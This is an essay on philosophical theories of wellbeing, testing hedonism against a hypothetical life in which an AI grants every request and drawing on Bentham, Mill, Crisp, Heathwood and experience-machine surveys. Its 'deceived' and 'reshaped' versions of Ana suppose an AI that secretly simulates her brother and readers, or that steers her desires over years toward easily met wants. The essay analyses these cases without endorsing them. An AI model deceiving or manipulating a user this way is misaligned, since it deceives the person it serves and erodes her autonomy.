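# How theories of wellbeing judge a life in which AI meets every request

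## The satisfied life and the three families of theory

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about what it consists of. Some say it is pleasure, some say it is getting what one wants, and others say it is having certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit people whether they want them or not. In most lives these things occur together, so the disagreement rarely changes how anyone judges a particular life.

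Suppose an artificial intelligence (AI) grants a person's every request and the person feels good throughout. This is the satisfied life, and it is a useful test case because it can contain plenty of one supposed good and very little of another. Under a theory of wellbeing, how good a life is for the person living it depends on certain facts about that life. Theories differ on which facts count, so they can lead to different judgements of the satisfied life.

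### The concept of wellbeing

Wellbeing concerns what is good *for* a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Giving money to charity may be morally good and good for the people who receive it, but whether it is good for the giver can still be an open question. So a life may be beautiful or admirable and still go badly for the person living it. Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, compares the difference between wellbeing and moral goodness to that between being healthy and being a saint.

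Wellbeing is also easy to confuse with its causes. In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, Heathwood (2020) points out that house fires make people worse off and clean water makes them better off, but only through what they lead to. The philosophical question is what is good for a person in itself. An AI that grants requests likewise affects someone's wellbeing only through what it brings about, and the theories differ over what it must ultimately bring about to benefit them. Knowing that an AI has granted every request is therefore not enough to judge how well someone's life is going.

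We can ask how well a person is doing this afternoon or how well their whole life goes, and the second question matters most here. Wellbeing can also be negative. A life of terrible and unending agony is worse for the person living it than no life at all.

A theory of wellbeing does not by itself imply any moral instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can hold a very demanding view of what makes a life good and also accept a strict liberal rule against interfering in anyone's life. So even if the satisfied life scores badly, it does not follow that anyone may take the AI away. Welfarism is the further view that wellbeing is the only thing of ultimate value, and people who reject it can still accept any of the theories below.

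### Three families, and two questions

The usual classification of these theories comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who sorted them into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists solely in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Desire theory is the view that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theory is the view that several things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Parfit's candidates for the list include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. He also suggests a list of bad things, including betrayal, manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity.

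The three kinds of theorist need different information to judge the same life. A hedonist needs to know only how the life felt throughout. A desire theorist needs to know what the person wanted and whether it happened. The person's feelings may not matter here, because a desire can come true without the person feeling fulfilled or even hearing of it. An objective-list theorist looks at what the person knew and did, and at their relationships with other people.

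A theory might tell us which things are good for people, and it might also explain why those things are good for them. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) illustrates the difference with a comparison from ethics. The Ten Commandments list wrong actions, while the divine-command theory explains that they are wrong because God forbids them. Somebody could accept the list and reject the explanation. Similarly, *Classifying theories of welfare* (Woodard, 2012) observes that people who agree that pleasure is good for us might think so for different reasons. They might think it is good because of how it feels, because we want it, because it is objectively good, or, as Woodard suggests, because Dionysus made it so.

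Fletcher and Woodard both object that Parfit's division mixes up the question of which things are good with the question of why they are good. Fletcher reads hedonism and objective-list theory as answers to the first question and desire theory as an answer to the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as less of a problem, since one can often restate the same theory as an answer to either question.

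Theorists who agree that something is bad for a person may disagree about why, and that disagreement can lead to different verdicts. In Parfit's example, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist may agree that it is bad for a person to be deceived. The desire theorist thinks it is bad because the person wants not to be deceived, while the objective-list theorist thinks people want not to be deceived because it is bad for them. Their verdicts match as long as the person has that desire. If an AI removed it, which might be possible, only the objective-list theorist would still see a harm.

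Parfit's division into three families also has gaps. Clark calls the objective-list family an "everything else bin" and notes that the philosopher Wayne Sumner's theory fits none of the three. Sumner holds that wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life, as long as that satisfaction does not rest on fundamental errors about that life. On his account, a woman who is happy because she falsely believes that her husband adores her does not have wellbeing.

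Parfit closed the appendix with a fourth option, now usually called hybrid theory. On this view, wellbeing requires, or is increased by, a positive attitude toward something worth having. Knowledge that a person doesn't care about would do little for them, as would delight in something worthless. Parfit did not commit himself, though Heathwood suspects that he liked this option best.

### Four versions of Ana's life

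Many different lives fit the description "the AI grants every request and she feels good." Imagine a woman called Ana who, before she had the AI, especially wanted to write a novel herself and to be close to her brother, whom she had drifted away from.

In the **plain version**, Ana keeps both wants. She asks the AI for a novel set in the town where she grew up, and it writes a good one. Real people read it and send her letters. She also asks for help with her brother. The AI gets them talking, and they now speak by video every Sunday. Everything she believes about this is true, including that she did not write the book. Even in this version, her request for a novel differs from what she wanted, which was to write one herself.

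The **deceived version** has the same requests in it and the same Sundays. But the letters come from simulated readers, and the brother on the screen is a simulation as well. Her real brother has not heard from her in years. Ana never finds out. (The case is a partial relative of the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined device for giving people whatever experiences they like.)

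In the **reshaped version**, the AI has spent several years steering Ana towards wants that are easy to meet. It never lies to her, but it responds a little more warmly when she asks for small things, and it lets the subject of the novel drop. She now wants a new episode of her favourite series every evening, a hot bath and a puzzle of the right difficulty, and she gets them. She has no wish to write and seldom thinks of her brother.

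Heathwood describes a similar case, in which an eccentric billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. Heathwood believes the new life would be better for the person who accepted the offer, but says he would turn it down. Ana's case differs in that nobody made her an offer, and this difference may matter.

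In the **informed version**, Ana's evenings are exactly the same as in the reshaped one, but she came to them by herself. She had written half a novel and knew what finishing it would be like, and she had spent a good summer with her brother. She thought about both, knowing the facts and under no pressure from the AI, and chose the series and the bath.

| Version | What Ana wants | Where the wants came from | Does she really get what she asks for? |
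|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | To write a novel; to be close to her brother | Her life before the AI | Yes |
| Deceived | The same as in the plain version | Her life before the AI | Partly; some of it only seems so |
| Reshaped | Small things that are easy to supply | Steering by the AI | Yes |
| Informed | The same small things | Her own choice, knowing the alternatives | Yes |

Comparing two versions is informative only if they differ in one respect, so we assume Ana feels equally good in all four. The plain and deceived versions differ in whether her beliefs about the world are true. The reshaped and informed versions differ in how she came to want what she wants. The plain and informed versions differ in what she wants and how she spends her days, provided plain Ana also knows her alternatives.

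People tend to compare plain Ana with reshaped Ana first, but this is a poor comparison because both the puzzles and the steering change. Someone who thinks reshaped Ana is worse off could be objecting to either one. The difference matters for informed Ana, who is also worse off if the problem is the puzzles but not if it is the steering.

### Loss compared with what?

Whether Ana has lost anything depends on the baseline we compare her life with, so ranking the versions does not settle it. People who argue about lives like hers often use different baselines without noticing. It helps to distinguish three of these baselines.

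The lowest is a life barely worth living. Parfit describes one in which nothing is bad and each day has a few small pleasures. It is only slightly better for the person than never having lived. Parfit thinks fifty excellent years would be better than such a life even if it continued indefinitely. Heathwood argues that enough drab years would be better than the fifty excellent ones. To avoid that dispute, we assume that all of Ana's lives, and the lives she is compared with, are the same length.

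The next life is a good present-day one, with reasonable health, some close friends, work that is mostly worth doing and the usual disappointments. Ana's life would be an example if she had never owned the AI.

The highest baseline is the best achievable life, the best one Ana could have had with the same technology. Writers on the long-term future use a similar baseline for whole civilisations. The essay *No easy eutopia* defines a "mostly-great future" as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future. One can likewise ask whether Ana's life has at least half the value of the best life she could have had.

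Some invented numbers show how far apart the baselines can be. Let never having lived score 0, a life barely worth living 1, a good present-day life 100 and the best achievable life 10,000. Suppose some theory gives Ana's satisfied life 150. Her life is far above the lowest baseline and 50 percent better than a good life today, but it falls 98.5 percent short of the best achievable life. An enthusiast and a critic could each cite a true figure without disagreeing about Ana. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* similarly warns that a whole future that reaches only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be hollow, and could be wildly better than the world today.

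Real theories seldom give numbers this neat. Changing the theory changes both Ana's score and the highest baseline, the best achievable life. For a hedonist, that is the life with the most pleasure, which may look nothing like the best achievable life for an objective-list theorist.

### Why the theories agree now and may not later

Some evidence suggests that the choice of theory matters little in ordinary life. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people in the United States hypothetical choices. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 a year with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with six. Participants said which option they would choose and which would make them happier. On average, the two answers matched 83 percent of the time.

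That is roughly what one would expect if pleasure and getting what one wants usually go together. The evidence is indirect, since the choices were imaginary and the happiness was a forecast. With predicted happiness held fixed, people leaned towards options that offered a sense of purpose, control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status. Choices matched predicted happiness least in scenarios modelled on decisions that the students in the sample considered important in their own lives. Choices about a novel or a brother are closer to those decisions than to a question about sleep.

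The theories agree because the things they value tend to cause one another. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, describes a chain in which developing virtues helps people achieve meaningful goals, achieving those goals satisfies them, and the satisfaction makes them happy. Each family of theory can equate wellbeing with a different link, but as long as the chain holds, improving one link tends to improve the others. For example, Ana could once get the pleasure of having written a novel only by writing it. She could get a brother's company only from her brother, because nobody could have impersonated him for thirty years.

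An AI like hers can break the chain by changing her circumstances, supplying the finished book without the writing, or the feeling of company without the company. It can also change her desires, so that she comes to want only what is easy to provide. The more directly people can aim at one link, the less reason there is to expect the rest to follow. For this reason, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that lives optimised for pleasure and lives optimised for preferences will grow less alike.

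This also limits what we can learn about the theories from ordinary experience. Even if hedonism has always led to sensible judgments about the people we know, desire theory and most objective lists have led to much the same judgments, so their record doesn't help us choose between them when we judge Ana's life.

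## Hedonism: how much pleasure the life contains

A hedonist scores Ana's life by adding up its pleasures and subtracting its pains. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham explained this method in 1789, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, and it is still the simplest form of the theory.

### Bentham's sum

Bentham lists seven things to consider when estimating the pleasures and pains that an act will cause. They include how likely a pleasure is, how soon it will come and how many people will feel it. Most of them matter only for making predictions or for adding up the pleasures of several people. Once one person has had a pleasure, its value depends on how intense it was and how long it lasted. Bentham sums the values of that person's pleasures, does the same for the pains, and takes the balance. He doesn't say how to combine intensity and duration, but the natural reading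 is that they multiply:

wellbeing = sum of (intensity × duration) over all pleasures − sum of (intensity × duration) over all pains

In *Mill on Utilitarianism*, Roger Crisp (1997) gives an example in which a minute of drinking blended whisky is worth one unit of pleasure, and a minute of drinking fine single malt is worth two because the pleasure is twice as intense. Three minutes of the malt are worth six units, and three minutes of the blend are worth three. But if taking the malt makes you look greedy in front of your host, you may also suffer four minutes of embarrassment, each worth minus one unit. The malt then gives you two units, so you would have done better with the blend.

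The sum makes sense only if pleasure comes in amounts, with a zero point and equal units, as weight does. Bentham did not expect anyone to do the arithmetic before every decision, but hedonism requires the amounts to exist, even if nobody can measure them.

One evening in the reshaped version of Ana's life, she watches her series for 60 minutes at intensity 2, has a bath for 30 minutes at intensity 3 and does a puzzle for 45 minutes at intensity 2. That makes 120 + 90 + 90 = 300 units of pleasure. She feels good throughout, so there are no pains to subtract.

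### What a pleasure is

Hedonists disagree about what a pleasure is, and we need to know that before we can add pleasures up. On one view, pleasure is a single feeling, like nausea or the sensation of red, that occurs whenever we enjoy something. Heathwood, reviewing Crisp's later book *Reasons and the Good* (2006), tests this view on sunbathing, cold lemonade, a hard crossword clue and a gripping drama, which don't seem to have any one feeling in common. Feldman (1997), in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, denies that any such feeling exists, and adds that if it were the only good thing, nothing good would ever have happened.

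Crisp still thinks that pleasure is a matter of how experiences feel. On his account, the feelings of sunbathing and of drinking lemonade are different ways of being enjoyable, much as red and blue are different ways of being coloured. Heathwood objects that this doesn't explain why those feelings are the enjoyable ones. He also argues that pleasure isn't part of the sensation, because a perfume can go on smelling the same after we have stopped liking it. Similarly, a professional taster may be sick of wine by the hundredth glass and still classify every wine correctly.

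Cases like these lead many philosophers to treat pleasure as an attitude. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, sets out this kind of hedonism as a scoring rule. The score rises each time a person takes pleasure in something for its own sake, and falls each time something pains them for its own sake, by the intensity of the pleasure or pain. The rule doesn't mention duration, so a long pleasure presumably has to count as many short ones. On this account, Ana's warm bath is a pleasure because she is pleased to be feeling its warmth. Someone who wanted only peace and quiet, and got it, could have a life full of pleasure with few pleasant sensations.

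The attitude account has problems too. Someone can be pleased to be getting some exercise without enjoying the exercise, so being pleased about a fact may not be the same as enjoyment. Good moods are also a difficulty because they often aren't about anything, and much of Ana's contentment could be a mood of this kind.

Parfit describes another option, preference-hedonism. On this view, pleasures have in common only that we want them while we are having them, and one experience is more pleasant than another if we prefer it. His most extreme example is Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric and confused. A preference-hedonist says that thinking clearly in torment was better for Freud, even though most people would call the euphoria more pleasant.

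Heathwood goes further and reduces pleasure to desire and belief. He argues that to be pleased about something is to want it for its own sake and to believe that one has it. He once craved a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, and when he got some he hated it. He doesn't count this as getting what he wanted without pleasure, because he says the desire disappeared with the first mouthful. If he is right, the best version of hedonism and the best version of desire theory are the same theory.

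Each account requires different facts about Ana. If pleasure is a felt quality, we need to know how the bath feels. If it is an attitude, we need to know what she is pleased about and how strongly. A preference-hedonist asks how much she wants the experience and how she would rank it against others she might have had. We don't need to know on any of these accounts whether the brother on the screen is real, because people can take pleasure in something false. Heathwood notes that Al Gore took delight for a while in winning an election he hadn't won.

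### The same score in every version

On a Sunday in the plain version, Ana talks to her brother for 75 minutes at intensity 2, reads letters about the novel for 30 minutes at intensity 3 and rereads a chapter for 30 minutes at intensity 2. Her total is 150 + 90 + 60 = 300 units, the same as reshaped Ana gets from the series, the bath and the puzzle. The totals match because we assumed that Ana feels equally good in every version.

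Deceived Ana can be scored without that assumption. Every minute of her Sunday feels exactly like plain Ana's, so she also gets 300. Crisp gives the example of a spy who learns every intimate detail of your life without your ever finding out. If the spying doesn't change your experiences, you are no worse off on any account based only on experiences. A preference-hedonist agrees, even if you strongly want not to be deceived. Parfit explains that this view counts only preferences about features of your life that you could detect by introspection, and an undetected lie is not such a feature.

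Informed Ana's evenings are the same as reshaped Ana's, so she gets 300 as well. The series is equally enjoyable whether Ana chose it after writing half a novel or after years of coaxing. A hedonist could criticise the steering if it had made her anxious, or call the deception reckless because she might have found out. Bentham describes this risk by calling a pleasure less pure the more likely it is to bring pain afterwards. But Ana felt good throughout and never found out, so a hedonist subtracts nothing from her score.

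### Why contentment can still be a loss

Positive feelings guarantee only that the score is above zero. Suppose the AI could have given Ana 135 minutes of pleasure at intensity 100. That evening would be worth 13,500 units, and her actual evening is worth about 2 percent of that. She is never unhappy and always gets what she requests, but she doesn't request intense pleasure. A follower of Bentham who compares her life with the best achievable one has to conclude, in all four versions, that she has missed nearly all the pleasure she could have had.

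This gives a hedonist an unusual complaint about the reshaped version, which is that the steering should lead somewhere more enjoyable. The hedonist doesn't object to steering itself. Informed Ana's careful choice doesn't settle the matter either. She knew what finishing the novel would be like, but she may have had no idea what an evening at intensity 100 would be like. Even if she had known, a hedonist could say that she chose badly.

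The figure of 100 is made up, and it isn't obvious how intense human pleasure could become or what the figure means. Crisp points out that intensity could be the strength of a feeling, like the vividness of a colour, or it could depend on how much the person values the experience. On the second reading, rapture rates 100 only if Ana would value one minute of it as much as 50 minutes of her series, and she might not.

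For a preference-hedonist, whether Ana has lost anything depends on which preferences count. If only her actual preferences count, and she knew both evenings and preferred the mild one, it would be the better experience for her, as torment was for Freud. Parfit shows why actual preferences are not enough. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would not regret either choice. If only the preferences he ends up with count, each evening is better than the other, which is impossible. So he also counts the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and compares their strength. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have stayed at home, then staying at home is better. Ana is mildly glad of her evening, and an enraptured Ana would presumably be much gladder of hers, in which case the mild evening is a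 loss.

On Heathwood's account, the intensity of a pleasure is the intensity of a desire that a person believes to be satisfied. The AI could therefore raise Ana's score without improving her bath, just by making her want the bath more.

### The oyster

So far Ana's lives have all been the same length. In Bentham's sum, duration can make up for intensity, and 45 of her mild evenings are worth as much as one evening of rapture. If the AI could also make her live 45 times as long, she would have lost no pleasure overall.

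Crisp describes an extreme case in which an angel offers a soul in heaven a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be popular and cheerful, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like floating in a warm bath while very drunk, but the soul can decide how long the oyster's life lasts.

If Haydn's pleasure has an average intensity of 50 and the oyster's has 0.01, Haydn's 77 years contain as much pleasure as 385,000 oyster years, and any longer oyster life contains more. We can't object that the oyster would get bored, because Crisp stipulates that it enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first. Many people nevertheless think that no oyster life, however long, could be better than Haydn's.

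Heathwood thinks the oyster case combines two objections, that the oyster's pleasures are crude and that they are monotonous. Someone who spent millennia enjoying the same witty line of Jane Austen would have a refined pleasure with no variety, and that life isn't very appealing either. Both objections can be raised against reshaped Ana's evenings, although new episodes give her some variety.

Some hedonists choose the oyster's life. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* adapts an argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer to conclude that this life is better by orders of magnitude. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that for any population of happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better, and that the intuition against this may be distorted in several ways. It seems fair to suspect the same of our intuition about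 the oyster. Nobody can picture 385,000 years, so we probably imagine a much shorter, dull stretch of time instead. This makes the intuition less trustworthy, but it takes a further argument to show that mild pleasure adds up without limit.

### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill proposed that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He thought some are so much better than others that people who know both would not give up the better kind for any amount of the other. On this view, one of Haydn's pleasures, such as conducting his own symphony at Oxford, could be worth more than any length of basking. The two pleasures then have no common scale, so we cannot say how many units better the higher one is.

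Whether a pleasure is higher depends on what we compare it with. Crisp would prefer the taste of a good cappuccino to any amount of scratching an itch, but he wouldn't give up reading philosophy for any amount of cappuccino.

On Mill's view, reshaped and informed Ana could score lower if the pleasures of writing, or of a brother's company, are higher than those of a series and a bath. Plain Ana has her brother but didn't write the novel, so she might lose something too. But Mill tells us to consult people who know both kinds of pleasure, and informed Ana, who chose the bath, is one of them. Mill can answer that she is only one judge, and that he asks for the verdict of all or almost all of them, or of the majority where they disagree. Crisp adds that the judges only provide evidence about which pleasure is better, so they could be mistaken. Still, a follower of Mill who thinks informed Ana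 has lost something needs other people who have tried both lives and chosen differently.

Critics have long argued that Mill faces a dilemma. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, then enough of a lower pleasure should match their value, and Mill's view is no different from Bentham's. If they are better because they are noble, then nobility is a good in its own right, and Mill is no longer a hedonist. Crisp (2017) thinks Mill can avoid this dilemma because the nature of a pleasure might affect how pleasant it is, just as its length and intensity do, and pleasantness could still be the only thing that makes it good. A higher pleasure can then be more pleasant because of its nature, even if lemonade on a hot day is more intense. If someone asks why its nature has this effect, Mill can reply that it just does, and Bentham has no better answer when asked why intensity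 matters.

This keeps Mill a hedonist. But Crisp objects that if nobility can make a pleasure more valuable, it is hard to see why a noble experience without pleasure couldn't add value to a life.

In *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, Saunders gives a milder reading of Mill, in which quality and quantity trade off against each other, as they do with wine. Saunders argues that Mill can still answer the oyster case on this reading. Crisp thinks Mill can answer it only if no amount of the oyster's pleasure could equal Haydn's. Otherwise, if quality made Haydn's life a few thousand times better, a follower of Bentham could ask the angel to make the oyster's life a few thousand times longer.

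In *Reasons and the Good*, Crisp makes the bolder claim that Haydn's life contains more enjoyment than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives. He imagines a woman who has just drunk a glass of lemonade and finished *Pride and Prejudice*. She might say that she would never enjoy the drink as much as the novel, however long the drink lasted. Heathwood finds it almost inconceivable that amounts of enjoyment could work like this. It would seem to follow that Heathwood will get more enjoyment from the next Mark Twain quotation he hears than everyone in history has had from great meals and massages. He suspects the woman really means that the novel is better, or more important to her. She could plausibly think that, but it is a judgement about value, not about how much she enjoyed either one.

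### Adjusting pleasures for truth and worth

Feldman's book *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) examines more direct ways of changing the score. We could keep the attitude account of pleasure but give a pleasure less weight when its object is false or isn't worth enjoying. Heathwood suggests giving every possible object of pleasure a number for how much it deserves to be enjoyed. The worst objects could have negative numbers, so enjoying them would make a life worse.

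Suppose one adjustment to Ana's scores counts pleasure in something false at half its value, and a separate adjustment does the same for pleasure in the series, the bath and the puzzle. In the deceived version, 240 of the 300 units of pleasure come from the call and the letters.

| Version | Pleasure, unadjusted | Adjusted for truth | Adjusted for worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 300 | 300 | 300 |
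| Deceived | 300 | 180 | 300 |
| Reshaped | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Informed | 300 | 300 | 150 |

Neither adjustment distinguishes reshaped Ana from informed Ana. To do that, we would have to adjust for how each came to enjoy what she enjoys.

Feldman himself doesn't adopt either adjustment for scoring lives. He thinks people who mark down false pleasures are looking at the life from the outside when they should be imagining what it is like to live it. The sum already includes any disturbance the falsehood causes the person, so there is nothing to correct. He has more sympathy for the adjustment for worth, but he suspects its supporters are projecting their own tastes onto other people.

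Heathwood also defends the unadjusted score. He thinks that deceived lives and lives of base pleasure are high in wellbeing, and that we look down on them because they do badly in other respects, such as dignity, virtue or achievement. This is a reasonable account of Ana's puzzles, but it is less convincing for deceived Ana, whose real brother hasn't heard from her in years. Most people would call that bad for her, and they don't seem to mean that she lacks dignity or achievement.

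It is also doubtful whether the adjusted views are still hedonism. Feldman says they are, because only pleasures and pains receive a score. A reviewer of his book objects that they abandon the idea behind hedonism, that a life gets better only by containing more pleasure or less pain. The table supports this objection, because plain and deceived Ana have the same amount of pleasure but their scores differ by 120 units once we adjust for truth. Something besides pleasure must explain the difference. Mill can avoid the objection if Crisp is right that the quality of a pleasure affects how pleasant it is. The truth adjustment can't be defended this way, because whether Ana's brother is real has no effect on how pleasant she finds the call. Heathwood describes the view that adjusts for worth as a hybrid of hedonism and objective-list theory, which seems more accurate.

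## What the experience machine shows about a life that only feels good

A hedonist gives plain Ana and deceived Ana the same 300 units for their Sundays, although plain Ana is talking to her brother and deceived Ana is talking to a simulation of him. The best-known argument against this verdict comes from Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). For decades many philosophers thought the argument decisively refuted hedonism, and Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists 28 authors who stated or implied that it did. Surveys since about 2010 have made that confidence harder to justify.

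### Nozick's machine

Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who can give you any experience you like by stimulating your brain. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you believe they are real. Other people can plug in too, so you don't need to stay outside to look after them. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life.

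Nozick thinks we have three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. First, we care about actually doing things, as well as how it feels to do them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone floating in a tank isn't any sort of person, since there is no answer to whether they are brave, kind or witty. Third, he says the machine limits us to a reality that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper.

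Nozick revised the thought experiment in *The Examined Life* (1989). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, users of the first machine plug in for two years at a time, while users of the second stay in for life. When Weijers tested the older wording, 9 percent of those who refused gave reasons like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which could lead a hedonist to refuse too.

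Written out as an argument against hedonism, the case has four steps:

1. If hedonism is true, then the life with the greater balance of pleasure over pain is better for you.
2. Life on the machine would have a greater balance of pleasure over pain than your life outside it.
3. Life on the machine would not be better for you.
4. So hedonism is false.

Nearly all the dispute is about step 3. The usual evidence for it is that most people say they would refuse to plug into the machine, but people sometimes refuse things that would be good for them. Heathwood would turn down the billionaire's offer of a new life even though he thinks he would be better off accepting it. A parent might refuse the machine for their children's sake, despite Nozick's instruction to set such things aside.

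Even if everyone who refuses the machine thinks reality is good for them, they could be mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about living in the real world for its own sake, and the best explanation is supposed to be that living there is good for them. The argument fails if there is a better explanation of why people refuse.

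### Two finished lives

There is a version of the argument in which nobody has to decide whether to plug in. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, sets it out even though he wants philosophers to take hedonism more seriously. He describes a pleasant, full and freely chosen life in which someone writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. A second life feels exactly the same from beginning to end, but the person spends it on a machine. The argument then runs as follows:

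1. The two lives contain the same experiences, and so the same pleasures and pains.
2. If hedonism is true, they are equally good for the people who live them.
3. The life in the real world is better for the person who lives it.
4. So hedonism is false.

The philosopher Eden Lin defends this approach in *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016). One advantage is that both lives are over, so we aren't asked to give up our own life or trust a strange device. Another is that the argument relies on a much weaker premise. In Nozick's original case, reality has to be valuable enough to outweigh a great deal of extra pleasure, while here it only has to have some value. Someone who would happily plug in to escape a miserable life could still think the real life is slightly better when the pleasures are equal, and that would be enough to refute hedonism.

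The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives a similar example that doesn't involve a machine. He compares a businessman whose family loves him and whose colleagues respect him with another whose life feels the same, but whose family and colleagues are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most of us would say that the first man's life goes better.

### Asking people to leave the machine

If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, people who discover that they are already connected to one should want to leave. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine an official telling them that their whole life so far had been a simulation. In the wording quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), the official explains that they had been connected by mistake. They can go back to their real life,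 or they can stay connected and have the memory of the conversation removed.

De Brigard varied what the students were told about their real life, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results. Of those who were told nothing about it, 54 percent wanted to leave the machine. Of those who were told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13 percent did. The third group learned that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 50 percent of them wanted to leave. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 percent, which makes the preference for the machine look much stronger than it was.)

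In the Monaco version, half the students chose to stay in the machine. Anyone who cares about reality had a reason to leave, and so did anyone who cares about pleasure, if millionaires in Monaco enjoy their lives. De Brigard attributes the students' choice to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to remain as they are. In another version, he told students that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 percent chose to stay.

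Each group had at most 24 students, and De Brigard did not give any of them Nozick's original question for comparison. The philosopher Basil Smith offers another explanation of why they stayed. He argues that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know and the places they are used to, and that it may be quite rational to want to keep them. Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, stressing that they would have to start again if they left, and 71 percent preferred to stay.

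Smith's explanation doesn't support Nozick's, because the friends De Brigard's participants wanted to keep were simulated. But status quo bias still affects De Brigard's test. It now favors staying in the machine, because the machine is the status quo.

### Asking about a stranger

Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. In August 2012, students in four first-year marketing and philosophy classes each received one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who answered Nozick's own question, 84 percent preferred reality, but many of their reasons had little to do with the value of reality. About a third of those who refused the machine ignored some part of the description, for example by worrying that it would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people.

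Philosophers make the same mistakes. Ben Bramble argued in 2016 that the machine couldn't supply the pleasures of love and friendship because artificial intelligence was too primitive, although Nozick stipulates that the machine can. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality had made mistakes like these, compared with 39 percent of the non-philosophers who chose it.

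Weijers prefers a scenario about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life on a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place on the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Participants had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and friends and assuming that the machine never fails. Of these participants, 55 percent chose the machine, compared with 16 percent for Nozick's version.

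*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) breaks this increase of about 40 percentage points into parts. Removing irrelevant details from the story added 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and saying that the stranger had already spent half his life on the machine added another 12. So status quo bias accounts for part of the increase, but less than half, unless it also explains some of the effect of choosing for a stranger.

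Weijers concludes that the answers neither refute hedonism nor strongly support it. This seems right, but the result is still awkward for hedonists. The participants knew that the machine would be vastly more enjoyable for Boris, so a hedonist should not have found the choice close, yet 45 percent thought he would do better in reality. Choosing the machine also doesn't make someone a hedonist. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that a person can value reality but value a large amount of pleasure more.

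People in later surveys resisted machines less than Weijers's students did. In a survey from the 2019 talk, 42 percent of 140 American adults said they should accept a permanent place on a machine. When another 101 people were told that all their family and friends were already in machines of their own, 68 percent accepted. Weijers takes this to show that people matter more to us than reality does. But real life would be lonelier and less pleasant without family or friends, so a hedonist could change their answer too.

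Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences and another that improves general functioning. They found that 29 percent of people would use the machine, 53 percent would take the first pill and 89 percent would take the second. Because the pills leave people in the real world, these figures are weak evidence of what reality is worth. But they suggest that people don't refuse the machine only because it is artificial, which matters for Ana, whose AI works in the real world.

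De Brigard still holds that the usual reading of these cases is wrong. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds the example of virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated experiences. Unlike Ana, though, those users know they are in a virtual world, and many of the characters they meet have real people behind them, which her simulated brother does not.

### When the pleasures are equal

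None of the surveys described so far compares two lives that feel the same. Rowland came closer by changing the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had apparently either ticked the wrong box or believed it would be safer or more pleasant.

Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a serious flaw. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and that only one of the 73 participants gave an explanation suggesting they saw none.

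*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) discusses a further difficulty. If choosing reality requires no sacrifice, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it in case hedonism is false. Even someone 99 percent convinced of hedonism would choose the real life for Boris. This is a good objection to relying on which life participants ticked, though it doesn't explain why most of Rowland's participants wrote that reality matters in itself.

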